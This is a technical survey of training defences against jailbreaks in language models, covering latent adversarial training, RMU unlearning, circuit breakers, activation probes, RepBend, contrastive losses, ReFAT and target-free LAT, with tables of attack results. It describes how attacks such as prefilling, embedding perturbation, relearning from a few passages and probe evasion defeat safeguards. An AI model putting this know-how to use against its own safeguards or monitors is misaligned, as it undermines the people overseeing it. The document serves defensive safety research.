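LAT made both unlearning methods more effective, lowering scores to about the level of guessing. It also made gradient ascent much less damaging to the rest of the model. But two passages of text were enough to undo much of the unlearning, and the model that had unlearned by gradient ascent returned to its original score. Two passages cannot contain the answers to a biology exam, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

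Across the biology and cybersecurity tests, relearning closed 74.7% of the performance gap between the unlearned and the original model when the unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had. LAT therefore made the knowledge harder to recover. But even the RMU model with LAT, which had scored at chance (25.0%), reached 43.0% after training on two examples, so its earlier score had not meant that the knowledge was gone.

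In 2024 experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, LAT suppressed unwanted behaviour more thoroughly and with less compute than the methods it was built on. The original, stronger hypothesis was that LAT would remove the circuitry behind the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support this but do not confirm it. The relearning experiment suggests that much of the circuitry remained, at least for knowledge.

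## How do circuit breakers stop a harmful answer?

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to keep refusing when something has shifted its activations towards compliance. Circuit breakers are for cases where refusal has failed and the model has started a harmful answer, and they aim to make it unable to finish. Zou and colleagues illustrate this with a jailbroken request for bomb-making instructions. The defended model writes "Sure, here's how to make a bomb: 1. Start with" and then only end-of-text markers.

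Circuit breakers rely on a language model writing its answer one token at a time. An attacker who gets past the refusal still needs the model to continue the harmful answer for perhaps several hundred more tokens, and each one gives a defence another chance to interrupt. The success of prefilling suggests that ordinary refusal training makes little use of these chances.

Zou and colleagues also argue that it is easier to cover harmful answers with training examples than harmful prompts, because there are endless ways to ask for a bomb recipe but the recipes are much alike. If the model uses the same internal states to write a recipe whatever the prompt, a developer only needs examples of harmful answers and doesn't have to anticipate attacks. But this is an assumption. A model might represent the recipe differently when writing in Thai, or as dialogue in a story, and training on plain English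 examples could then miss it.

### The ancestor: pushing activations towards a random vector

The method grew out of RMU, the unlearning technique that moves a model's activations on dangerous text towards a fixed random vector. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, and Andy Zou, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks worked on both RMU and circuit breakers. RMU starts by drawing a random vector *u* of length one, which stays the same throughout training. For each token *t* of a dangerous text, it compares the activation in the model being trained, $M_{\text{new}}(t)$, with a stretched copy of *u*:

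$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \big\| M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \big\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t} \big\| M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \big\|^2$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the dangerous and the harmless text, and *c* sets the length of the target vector. The second loss penalises any departure from the activations of the original model, $M_{\text{old}}$, on harmless text. Training minimises the first loss plus a multiple of the second. Li and colleagues took the dangerous biology texts from research papers and the harmless texts from Wikipedia. They measured the losses at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it.

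They found that long activation vectors in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer a more detailed explanation. If the training works, every token of a dangerous text has nearly the same activation, *cu* plus a small error ε. Let *g* be the layers above and *W* the final matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token. Then the scores are approximately

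$$W g(c\,u + \varepsilon) \;\approx\; W g(c\,u) + W\,\nabla g(c\,u)^{\top}\varepsilon .$$

The first term is the same for every dangerous text, and only the small error in the second term varies. The upper layers therefore receive almost no information about what the user asked. Dang and colleagues predict that the model will have little confidence in any next token and will write wrong answers or nonsense. The argument assumes an ideal case in which unlearning has succeeded at every token.

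In Li and colleagues' tests on Zephyr 7B, RMU brought the score on the WMDP biology questions close to the level of guessing, much as it later did for Sheshadri and colleagues. On the larger Yi 34B, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while the MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. They also tried GCG, the automated search for nonsense suffixes, on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG broke the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two prompts are very little evidence, but the result suggested that scrambling activations could make a model resist jailbreaks as well as lower its test scores.

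RMU had weaknesses too. It greatly lowered MMLU scores in virology and computer security, subjects that include a lot of harmless knowledge close to the dangerous material. According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), adding a single token from the dangerous texts to an otherwise harmless question can make a model trained with RMU misbehave, as a backdoor trigger would.

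It is also unclear how much knowledge RMU removes. Li and colleagues trained probes on the unlearned models' activations, and the probes answered only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But Sheshadri and colleagues later recovered much of it by retraining on two passages, and a post on the forum LessWrong is titled *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. The training also provides no explanation of what it changed. As *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out, neither a model's weights nor RMU's changes to them are interpretable by default.

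Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss as a defence against jailbreaks but dropped it because the length of the target vector needed extensive tuning and the training did not converge on Llama 3. In experiments, Dang and colleagues found that RMU's loss fails to converge when the activations are already longer than the target vector, which makes the method less effective in the middle and later layers. Zou and colleagues were training layers 10 and 20 of 32, so they may well have run into this problem. Dang and colleagues' own version adjusts the target's length to the activations.

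On Mistral, the RMU loss did converge, and it gave more protection than the loss the researchers eventually chose. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average with RMU, compared with 7.0% with the chosen loss. But the model scored 7.1 out of ten on MT-Bench with RMU, compared with 7.5. The researchers preferred a loss that was stable on both models and did less damage to ordinary performance.

### Representation rerouting

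The replacement is *representation rerouting*, which drops the random target and pushes the activations on harmful text away from their values in the original model.

Training needs two sets of text. The *circuit breaker set* contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safety training. They removed examples whose wording closely matched the test requests. The *retain set* contains ordinary conversations from UltraChat and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which come from XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

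Models that already refuse well, such as Llama 3, need two adjustments to the training data. When a training example begins with a harmful request, the model's activations may reflect its readiness to refuse, even when the text goes on to a harmful answer. Training would then disrupt the activations behind refusal, which the developer wants to keep, and might miss the ones behind harmful writing. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added correct refusals to the retain set, so that the model would still refuse normally and need the circuit breaker only if refusal failed.

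At each training step, the procedure draws a batch of texts from each set and runs both through two versions of the model. One is the original, *M*, and the other, $M_{cb}$, has a LoRA adapter whose weights are being trained. For a harmful text $x_s$, the loss is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, with negative values replaced by zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{M(x_s)\cdot M_{cb}(x_s)}{\|M(x_s)\|\,\|M_{cb}(x_s)\|} \right)$$

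A cosine of one means that the two vectors point the same way, and zero means that they are perpendicular. ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It stops the training from pushing the vectors any further apart once they are perpendicular. For a harmless text $x_r$, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\| M(x_r) - M_{cb}(x_r) \big\|$$

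The total is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training. At step *t* of *T*, with a constant α,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

For Llama 3, α was 10 and *T* was 150, so the weights on rerouting and retaining are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Putting almost all the weight on rerouting at first makes sense because a new LoRA adapter normally adds nothing to the model. The original and adapted models are still identical, so the retain loss is zero and the rerouting loss is at its maximum of one. The retain loss matters more once the adapter begins to change the activations, because it can then damage those for harmless text.

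Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to the twentieth. The rerouting loss covers both the user's text and the assistant's. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU because it doesn't include a search for attacks. Neither loss depends on the words the model would output. The only preferred replies to harmful requests in the training data are the refusals in the retain set, and the method uses those only to preserve the model's activations.

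### Why the answer turns to nonsense

A two-number example makes the rerouting loss concrete. Suppose the original model's activation at some token of a harmful answer is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Here are four places where training might move it:

| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 0/25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−40, 30) | 0/250 = 0 | 0 |
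| (−3, −4) | −25/25 = −1 | 0 |

The first move barely changes the direction, so the loss stays high. The other three bring the loss to zero, although they end in very different places. The loss ignores length, so (−40, 30) gives the same loss as (−4, 3).

Suppose that a later layer detects the harmful content by multiplying the activation by (3, 4) and adding up the products. The result used to be 25. With the new activation, (−4, 3), it is 0, so the layer no longer detects the content. Another part of the network might respond to the direction (−4, 3). Its result for this token rises from 0 to 25, for reasons unrelated to the text. Real layers are more complicated, but changes like these plausibly explain why a defended model tends to produce gibberish instead of a polite refusal, which nothing in the loss encourages.

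The retain loss is much stricter, because it is zero only if the activation stays the same. If (3, 4) had come from a harmless text, moving it to (4, 3) would give a loss of about 1.41, and doubling its length to (6, 8) would give a loss of 5, although the direction would be the same. For harmful text, an enormous number of activations give a loss of zero, and in 4,096 dimensions a direction picked at random has an even chance of being one that does. Even with a complete description of the training procedure, we therefore can't tell where the activations on harmful text end up, or how the later layers process them.

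A developer could choose a meaningful target instead of a random one. Zou and colleagues mention the refusal direction and the vector for the end-of-text token, but leave both to future work. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target with a vector associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned the hazardous knowledge, and also did better on a test of truthful answers. So this kind of training doesn't need a random target, and the choice of target can affect the model's behaviour on other tasks.

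### Results on language models

Zou and colleagues tested the defence on requests from *HarmBench*. The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by two measures of ordinary performance. R2D2 is the version of Mistral with adversarial training against GCG suffixes. AutoDAN generates readable jailbreak prompts automatically, and TAP-T reuses prompts from a search that attacked a different model.

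| Attack or test | Mistral 7B | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, rerouting | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3, rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
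| Translation into six languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered deeper activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| **Average success rate** | **76.7** | **31.7** | **9.8** | **38.1** | **3.8** |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM (average of six exams) | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

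Rerouting cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. The prefilling results fit the idea behind the method best. Prefilling skips the opening of the answer, which is the part refusal training mostly affects. Its success rate against Llama 3 fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. If rerouting had only made the model more likely to begin with a refusal, it should have helped much less against prefilling.

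Circuit breakers were weakest against PAIR and TAP-T on Mistral, where the attacks succeeded 23.3% and 17.5% of the time. Both attacks use fluent prompts that disguise the request, and they may succeed more often because some of the resulting answers look less like the plainly harmful text in the circuit breaker set. R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, which it had trained on, and against translated requests, but it was far more vulnerable to most of the other attacks.

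Average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, though scores on individual tests varied a bit more. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 84.8 to 82.6 for Mistral and from 78.6 to 76.8 for Llama 3. Mistral's score on school mathematics problems rose by about a point. Llama 3's refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

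Zou and colleagues describe the attacks behind these figures as unseen, and the training data contained no attack prompts. But they chose settings such as α by testing on ready-made attacks from *HarmBench*'s validation set, so those attacks had some influence on the final model.

The attacks may also have been optimised for the wrong goal. In the attack on the input vectors, Zou and colleagues optimised 20 added vectors to make the model begin with an affirmative answer. They ran the attack for at most 500 steps and stopped early once the model was likely enough to begin that way. This goal makes sense against a model that refuses, because the main difficulty is getting it to start, but a model with circuit breakers may start readily and break off ten words later. An attacker who knew about the defence would optimise for a complete and coherent answer. Later re-evaluations with modified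 attacks obtained much higher success rates.

It is hard to tell from the original papers alone whether rerouting protects better than latent adversarial training. Both teams used *HarmBench*'s grader to measure how often PAIR succeeded against the released Llama 3 8B. Sheshadri and colleagues got 54.0%, while Zou and colleagues, who also checked the grader's judgements by hand, got 18.7%. Because the results differ this much on the undefended model, small differences between the results for the defended models don't show which defence is better.

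### Cygnet

Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations, had the strongest results in the paper. It produced no harmful answers in nine of the ten test conditions. In the tenth, an attack on the input vectors, the attack succeeded 7.9% of the time. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench (8.21 to 8.05) and on the average of six exams (71.9 to 68.8).

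The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48, though Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude. The reduction is large, but the paper doesn't separate the contribution of circuit breakers from that of Cygnet's other methods. Cygnet's higher exam scores suggest that it also had some training that had little to do with safety, since rerouting alone slightly lowered Llama 3's scores.

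Cygnet is also a commercial product. Several of the paper's authors did the work at Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan (2024) presented Cygnet at its public launch in July as an example of a model tuned for maximum safety, and invited companies to ask how to make their own models as resilient. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* attributes the improvement to "a set of state-of-the-art techniques" without listing them, and acknowledges that no existing model can guarantee absolute safety. Cygnet shows that an 8-billion-parameter model could do very well on these tests, but other researchers can't use it to learn which technique was responsible.

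### Images and tools

If circuit breakers act on the harmful answer, they should also work when the attack isn't text. Zou and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which attaches an image encoder to a language model. They left the encoder unchanged and trained adapters only in layers 14 to 16 of the language model. The attack made small changes to a picture's pixels, each up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, to make the model begin by agreeing to help. Image classifiers are notoriously hard to defend against such changes.

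The researchers hand-labelled the answers to 133 harmful combinations of picture and text. They compared the defence with a safety prompt, an instruction to refuse anything harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary picture | Harmful answers, altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| With a safety prompt | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| With rerouting | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The safety prompt worked fairly well until the model was attacked, and then it stopped working. Rerouting still prevented most harmful answers under attack, and the model's scores on two tests of visual understanding stayed within half a point of the original. Altered pictures still drew harmful answers in 22.9% of cases involving illegal activity, but in none involving hate speech or malware.

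A second experiment tested *agents*, models that act by calling functions, such as one for sending email. It used 100 harmful requests, including one to send a woman an email saying that she had won a $10 million lottery and had to reply to claim it. Llama 3 made the harmful call for 58% of the requests, or 82% when the experimenters forced its reply to start with the function's name, a method much like prefilling. A safety prompt reduced these rates to 29% and 78%, while rerouting reduced them to 8% and 14%. With rerouting, the model's score on harmless function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

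For each experiment, Zou and colleagues added harmful examples of the new kind to the circuit breaker set, so neither tests whether training on text alone protects against pictures or function calls. They suggest that developers could deal with problems like dishonesty or power-seeking in the same way, by changing the examples. That would be much harder. Recipes for explosives are easy to collect, but a dishonest answer may look exactly like an honest one to somebody who doesn't know the facts, and then there is no obvious set of examples to train on.

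### Which choices mattered

Zou and colleagues also trained versions of the defence with one ingredient changed, and averaged the success rates of six attacks on each.

Removing the requests from some harmful training examples made the model more robust. Without those edited examples, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the standard version. Adding refusals to the retain set made the model less robust, and leaving them out lowered the success rate to 0.6%. But leaving them out also made the model worse at ordinary tasks, so the standard version is a compromise.

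The choice of loss mattered more. One alternative to RMU's fixed target was a new random target at every training step, with the loss comparing only directions. This worked when the random vectors had only positive entries, with attacks succeeding 9.7% of the time on Llama 3, but training failed when the entries were centred on zero. A likely explanation is that vectors with only positive entries all point in roughly the same direction, so on average they pull the activations towards one place, giving training a consistent signal. Vectors centred on zero point in all directions, so their pulls would cancel out. Rerouting gets a consistent signal more simply, from the model's original activations.

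The ranking was different on Mistral, where attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time with random positive targets and 7.0% with rerouting, though the random targets also reduced performance somewhat. The argument for the cosine loss is that it was reliable and did little damage to performance. There is no sign that it is uniquely effective at disrupting harmful answers.

To vary the kind of harm in the training data, Zou and colleagues divided the harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama 3 model on each, and tested all six models on every category. Each row below gives one model's attack success rates in percent.

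| Trained on | General harm | Misinformation | Illegal activity | Harassment | Cybercrime | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| Misinformation | 23.1 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 41.3 |
| Illegal activity | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| Harassment | 20.8 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 80.1 | 28.0 | 36.3 | 4.4 | 51.2 |
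| Chemical and biological | 32.9 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 1.6 |

Attacks on a model trained on cybercrime succeeded 4.4% of the time for requests about cybercrime, but 80.1% of the time for requests for misinformation. For the model trained on chemical and biological weapons, the average attack success rate on the other categories was about 51%. Judging by the main results, similar attacks succeed around 40% of the time against an undefended Llama 3, so this training gave little or no protection on other subjects. Training on general harm carried over much better, with an average success rate of about 9% on the other five categories, though attackers still got chemical and biological information 20.6% of the time. Four of the five models trained on other categories were weakest against requests about chemical and biological weapons, arguably the most important category.

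The table suggests that training disrupts activations associated with particular subjects, and that it protects more broadly when the examples are more varied. If training instead found and disabled a single internal process for harmful output, examples from any category should have been enough. However, Zou and colleagues report that Mistral's protection was relatively robust to changes of category, so how general the learned mechanism is may depend on the model as well as the data. In either case, the developer still has to foresee the kinds of harmful answer, though no longer every attack.

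### Would it be enough to watch for harmful text?

Rerouting changes the activations behind harmful answers. A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged, read its activations as it writes, and stop it when they look harmful. Zou and colleagues tested this with two probes trained on the same two sets of text. One was linear, meaning it computed a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and the other was a small neural network. The probe checked every token of the answer, and if it flagged any, the system replaced the answer with a refusal.

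A probe can catch more attacks if its threshold allows more false alarms, so the researchers set the threshold to stop about the same share of harmless conversations as the rerouted model refused. For Llama 3, both rates were 6.2%. They then measured how often plain requests and four kinds of attack succeeded.

| Defence | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, average |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
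| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting was better on average, but the better probe achieved about 96% of rerouting's reduction on Mistral and 87% on Llama 3. On Mistral, the probe did slightly better than rerouting against jailbreaks written by people and against altered input vectors.

The comparison favours the probes because the attackers did not know about them or try to evade them. An attacker with a copy of the system could search for a prompt that both produces a harmful answer and keeps the probe's score low. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can easily defeat probes. They attribute the good results here to checking the entire answer, which gives the probe many chances to detect harmful content. The two defences can also work together, with a probe detecting when a circuit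 breaker has been triggered so that the user gets a clear message instead of gibberish.

The small gap suggests that much of the protection in these tests could come from recognising harmful text as the model writes it. Rerouting must also involve some recognition, since the same adapter has to disrupt activations on harmful text and preserve them on harmless text. A probe is a separate classifier, so a developer can log its score, check it against examples and adjust it. Rerouting's recognition happens somewhere in the adapters of about twenty layers, and developers can't tell from the training where.

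## What have later methods changed?

The rerouting loss pushes activations on harmful text away from where they were but doesn't specify where they should go. Targeted LAT has other weaknesses because the developer must supply harmful answers for the adversary to aim at, and searching for each alteration takes many extra runs of the model. Most later methods keep one of these two approaches and replace the part that their developers thought weakest, though one from 2026 uses no training.

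### Representation Bending: a distance without a limit

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, April 2025) introduced RepBend, which rewrites the circuit-breaker loss. RepBend borrows from *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. That vector is usually the difference between activations on safe and unsafe text. Steering often generalises badly and can damage a model's reasoning, so RepBend uses differences between activations in a training loss instead.

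Let $v = M'(x) - M(x)$ be the change in activations on a text *x* between the original model *M* and the model in training, $M'$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_{\text{safe}}\| - \alpha\|v_{\text{unsafe}}\| - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, M')$$

The first term keeps activations on safe text where they were, and the second rewards moving activations on harmful answers far away. The third term draws the new model's activations on harmful requests together. In it, *A* is a set of these activations, and $\overline{\cos}(A)$ is their average cosine similarity over all pairs. The last term preserves the model's next-token probabilities on safe text.

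RepBend's second term rewards distance from the original representation, whereas rerouting's cosine depends only on direction. In the earlier two-number example, turning (3, 4) to (−4, 3) minimised the rerouting loss, and going on to (−40, 30) gained nothing. Those two points are 7.1 and 50.2 away from (3, 4), so RepBend's term rewards the second much more. It also rewards stretching (3, 4) to (6, 8), which doesn't change the direction.

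Yousefpour and colleagues intend the third term to gather the harmful activations around a single refusal-like direction, so that the model declines consistently instead of producing random text. Refusal does not appear in the formula, but the term probably works because *A* includes harmful requests followed by refusals. The first term holds the activations for those refusals in place, so the other harmful activations have to move towards them. This only partly worked. The defended Llama 3 refused to write a deceptive email, but when they forced it to start the email, it continued with random tokens.

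Yousefpour and colleagues trained adapters using activations from layer 20 upwards and tested eight attacks. Five use only prompts, and the other three are GCG, prefilling and altered input vectors. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, for the circuit-breaker models that Zou and colleagues released and for versions that Yousefpour and colleagues trained themselves.

| Defence | Mistral 7B, prompts | Mistral 7B, other three | Llama 3 8B, prompts | Llama 3 8B, other three |
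|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, as released | 11.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 13.9 | 28.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| RepBend | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

RepBend is clearly better on Mistral. On Llama, it does no better than the retrained circuit breakers against prompt attacks. Nearly all of its advantage there is against attacks that alter the input vectors, which succeeded 41.7% of the time against the retrained model and 3.3% of the time against RepBend. The retrained versions are the fairer comparison because RepBend's training data included jailbreak prompts and Zou and colleagues' data did not. Yousefpour and colleagues warn that RepBend can be sensitive to the weights on the four terms.

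### Contrastive learning: adding a place to stop

A loss that rewards distance without limit can fall forever. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that RepBend therefore needs careful rules for when to stop training. Their alternative, from June 2025, comes from *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. They show that rerouting already amounts to a contrastive loss of a kind that dates from 2006, and they replace it with a newer one, the *triplet loss*, first developed for recognising faces:

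$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\big)$$

Here *d* is a distance, *a* is the point being trained, *p* is a point it should be near, and *n* is one it should be far from. The loss reaches zero once *a* is closer to *p* than to *n* by the margin *m*.

Simko and colleagues use it twice. Write *h* and *b* for the original activations on a harmful and a harmless text, $h'$ and $b'$ for the new ones, and $\bar{h}'$ for the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. Apart from a KL term on harmless text, the loss is

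$$\alpha \max\big(0,\, d(b', b) - d(b', \bar{h}') + m_b\big) + \beta \max\big(0,\, d(h', \bar{h}') - d(h', h) + m_h\big)$$

The first part of the loss keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful group. Neither rerouting nor RepBend explicitly trains for this separation. The second part moves harmful activations away from their old positions and towards each other. With the paper's margin of 1,500, a harmful activation 200 from the harmful average and 1,000 from its old position has a loss of 700. If it moves to 1,700 from its old position while staying 200 from the average, the loss falls to zero and this part no longer moves it.

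Simko and colleagues also borrow an idea from LAT. Zou and colleagues deleted the requests from some training examples to get past the model's tendency to refuse. Simko and colleagues instead insert a small linear module at a random layer and train it to make the model give harmful answers. In this version, 30% of the harmful activations used in training come from a model under that attack.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in percent. REINFORCE-GCG is a variant of GCG that optimises for answers a judge rates as harmful, instead of answers with a fixed opening. For the attack that alters input vectors, the researchers tried six set-ups on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful answer to each.

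| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG, *HarmBench* grader | Altered input vectors, *HarmBench* grader | Altered input vectors, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet loss | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet loss with attack module | 3.8 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The two graders disagree enormously about the same answers. Simko and colleagues attribute this to the *HarmBench* grader, which often counts an answer as harmful because of its opening, even when the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers tend to produce such answers. The triplet defences are well ahead under StrongReject, but with 41 requests, the gap between 12.2% and 4.9% is five requests against two. Surprisingly, attacks that alter the input vectors beat RepBend 73.2% of the time here, compared with 3.3% in Yousefpour and colleagues' tests. Both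 tests used the same grader, but the attack here was a stronger version.

It is less clear which part of the new loss helps. As measured by StrongReject, the full loss allowed five successes in 41. When Simko and colleagues removed the push between harmless and harmful activations but kept the margin, the number fell to three. A version close to the original circuit breakers allowed nine. The margin and the grouping of harmful activations therefore seem to matter more than the push. On Mistral, the triplet loss only slightly outperformed circuit breakers.

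They also measured how well training on plain English text carries over to disguised text. They altered 159 harmful requests and answers with random capital letters and translations into five languages, then compared how far each defence moved the activations for the altered and plain versions, using the least affected version of each text. A ratio of one would mean that the defence moves disguised text as far as plain text. Circuit breakers scored 0.63, RepBend 0.70 and the full triplet loss 0.80, so all three carry over to a considerable degree, at least in the activations.

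The released RepBend model's score on school mathematics also fell, from 75.4% to 49.1%, while circuit breakers and the triplet loss stayed within about a point of the original model's score. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported a drop of only 1.2 points in their average over eight tests, which included the same mathematics test. A 26-point drop on that test alone would lower the average by 3.3 points, so the two teams must have measured something differently. The triplet version with the attack module takes up to 12 hours to train on one GPU, compared with 20 minutes for the original circuit breakers.

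### Refusal-feature adversarial training: removing refusal on purpose

Work on LAT mostly changed the attack the model trains against. The gradient search takes a lot of compute, and *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) argued that it might be unnecessary, because jailbreaks largely work by suppressing the refusal direction.

They collected successful jailbreaks of three models, using four kinds of attack, and measured how each attack changed the activations at the end of the request. On average the shift pointed away from refusal, much more than chance would predict. They then reran the jailbroken prompts with the component along the refusal direction reset to its average for the same requests without an attack. This stopped nearly all of the attacks and did not degrade the models' writing, which is good evidence that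 the attacks depended on weakening that component.

Their method, ReFAT, simulates the effect directly. For a harmful request *x* with refusal *c*, and a harmless request *u* with a helpful answer *y*, it minimises

$$-\,p\,\log P\big(c \mid x,\ \text{refusal direction removed}\big) - (1-p)\log P(c \mid x) - \log P(y \mid u)$$

averaged over the training data, where *p* is the probability of removing the direction. The model therefore has to learn to refuse without the signal it normally relies on. Training changes the activations, so the procedure recomputes the direction at every layer every four steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs with nothing removed.

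To support the shortcut, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length. When taken from the last few layers, the refusal direction was close to the most damaging. This is a weak test because almost every random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is harmless. Doing more damage than random directions doesn't show that the refusal direction is nearly as damaging as the worst one a gradient search could find.

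On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT did better than LAT against some attacks and worse against others. The LAT figures come from the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time against ReFAT and 9.1% against LAT, while PAIR succeeded 11.5% of the time against ReFAT and 20.7% against LAT. When the refusal direction was removed at test time, the ReFAT model gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time and the LAT model 45.0%, but the ReFAT model had been trained on exactly that attack. Yu and colleagues used Zou and colleagues' training data but did not test a circuit-breaker model. ReFAT's clearest advantage is that training takes less computation. Each step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

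Some GCG prompts still succeeded, often by making the model answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

### Target-free LAT: many directions and no preset answer

An adversary that aims at one harmful answer, or removes one direction, tends to make a model comply in the same plain way. Real jailbreaks can also lead it to comply in code, in another language or in character. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* tries to cover this variety without examples of harmful answers.

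The adversary learns 64 directions $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$. It adds each one to the activations at layer 10 on a batch of harmful requests and records the average change at layer 20. These 64 changes are the columns of a matrix *C*, and the adversary adjusts the directions to maximise its *nuclear norm* $\|C\|_*$, the sum of its singular values. The nuclear norm grows when the columns are longer and when they point in different directions. For example, two columns of length one give 1.41 if they are parallel and 2 if they are perpendicular. The model is then trained to refuse the harmful requests under all the directions and to answer harmless ones as before.

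The adversary's objective rewards only large and varied changes, with no term for harm. This relies on the assumption that a large change to a model about to refuse will often stop it from refusing. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% under random directions to about 70% after a few steps, and different directions led to code, role-play and other languages.

The table gives average StrongReject scores over seven attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer.

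| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

On Llama, about two thirds of the improvement over targeted LAT came from one attack, CodeChameleon, which hides the request in a programming task. Targeted LAT lowered the attack's score only from 22.3 to 19.2, while the target-free version lowered it to 8.3. This result and an experiment on Qwen both fit the claim that variety matters. In the Qwen experiment, the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 protected the model as well as all 512 did, and much better than one targeted direction.

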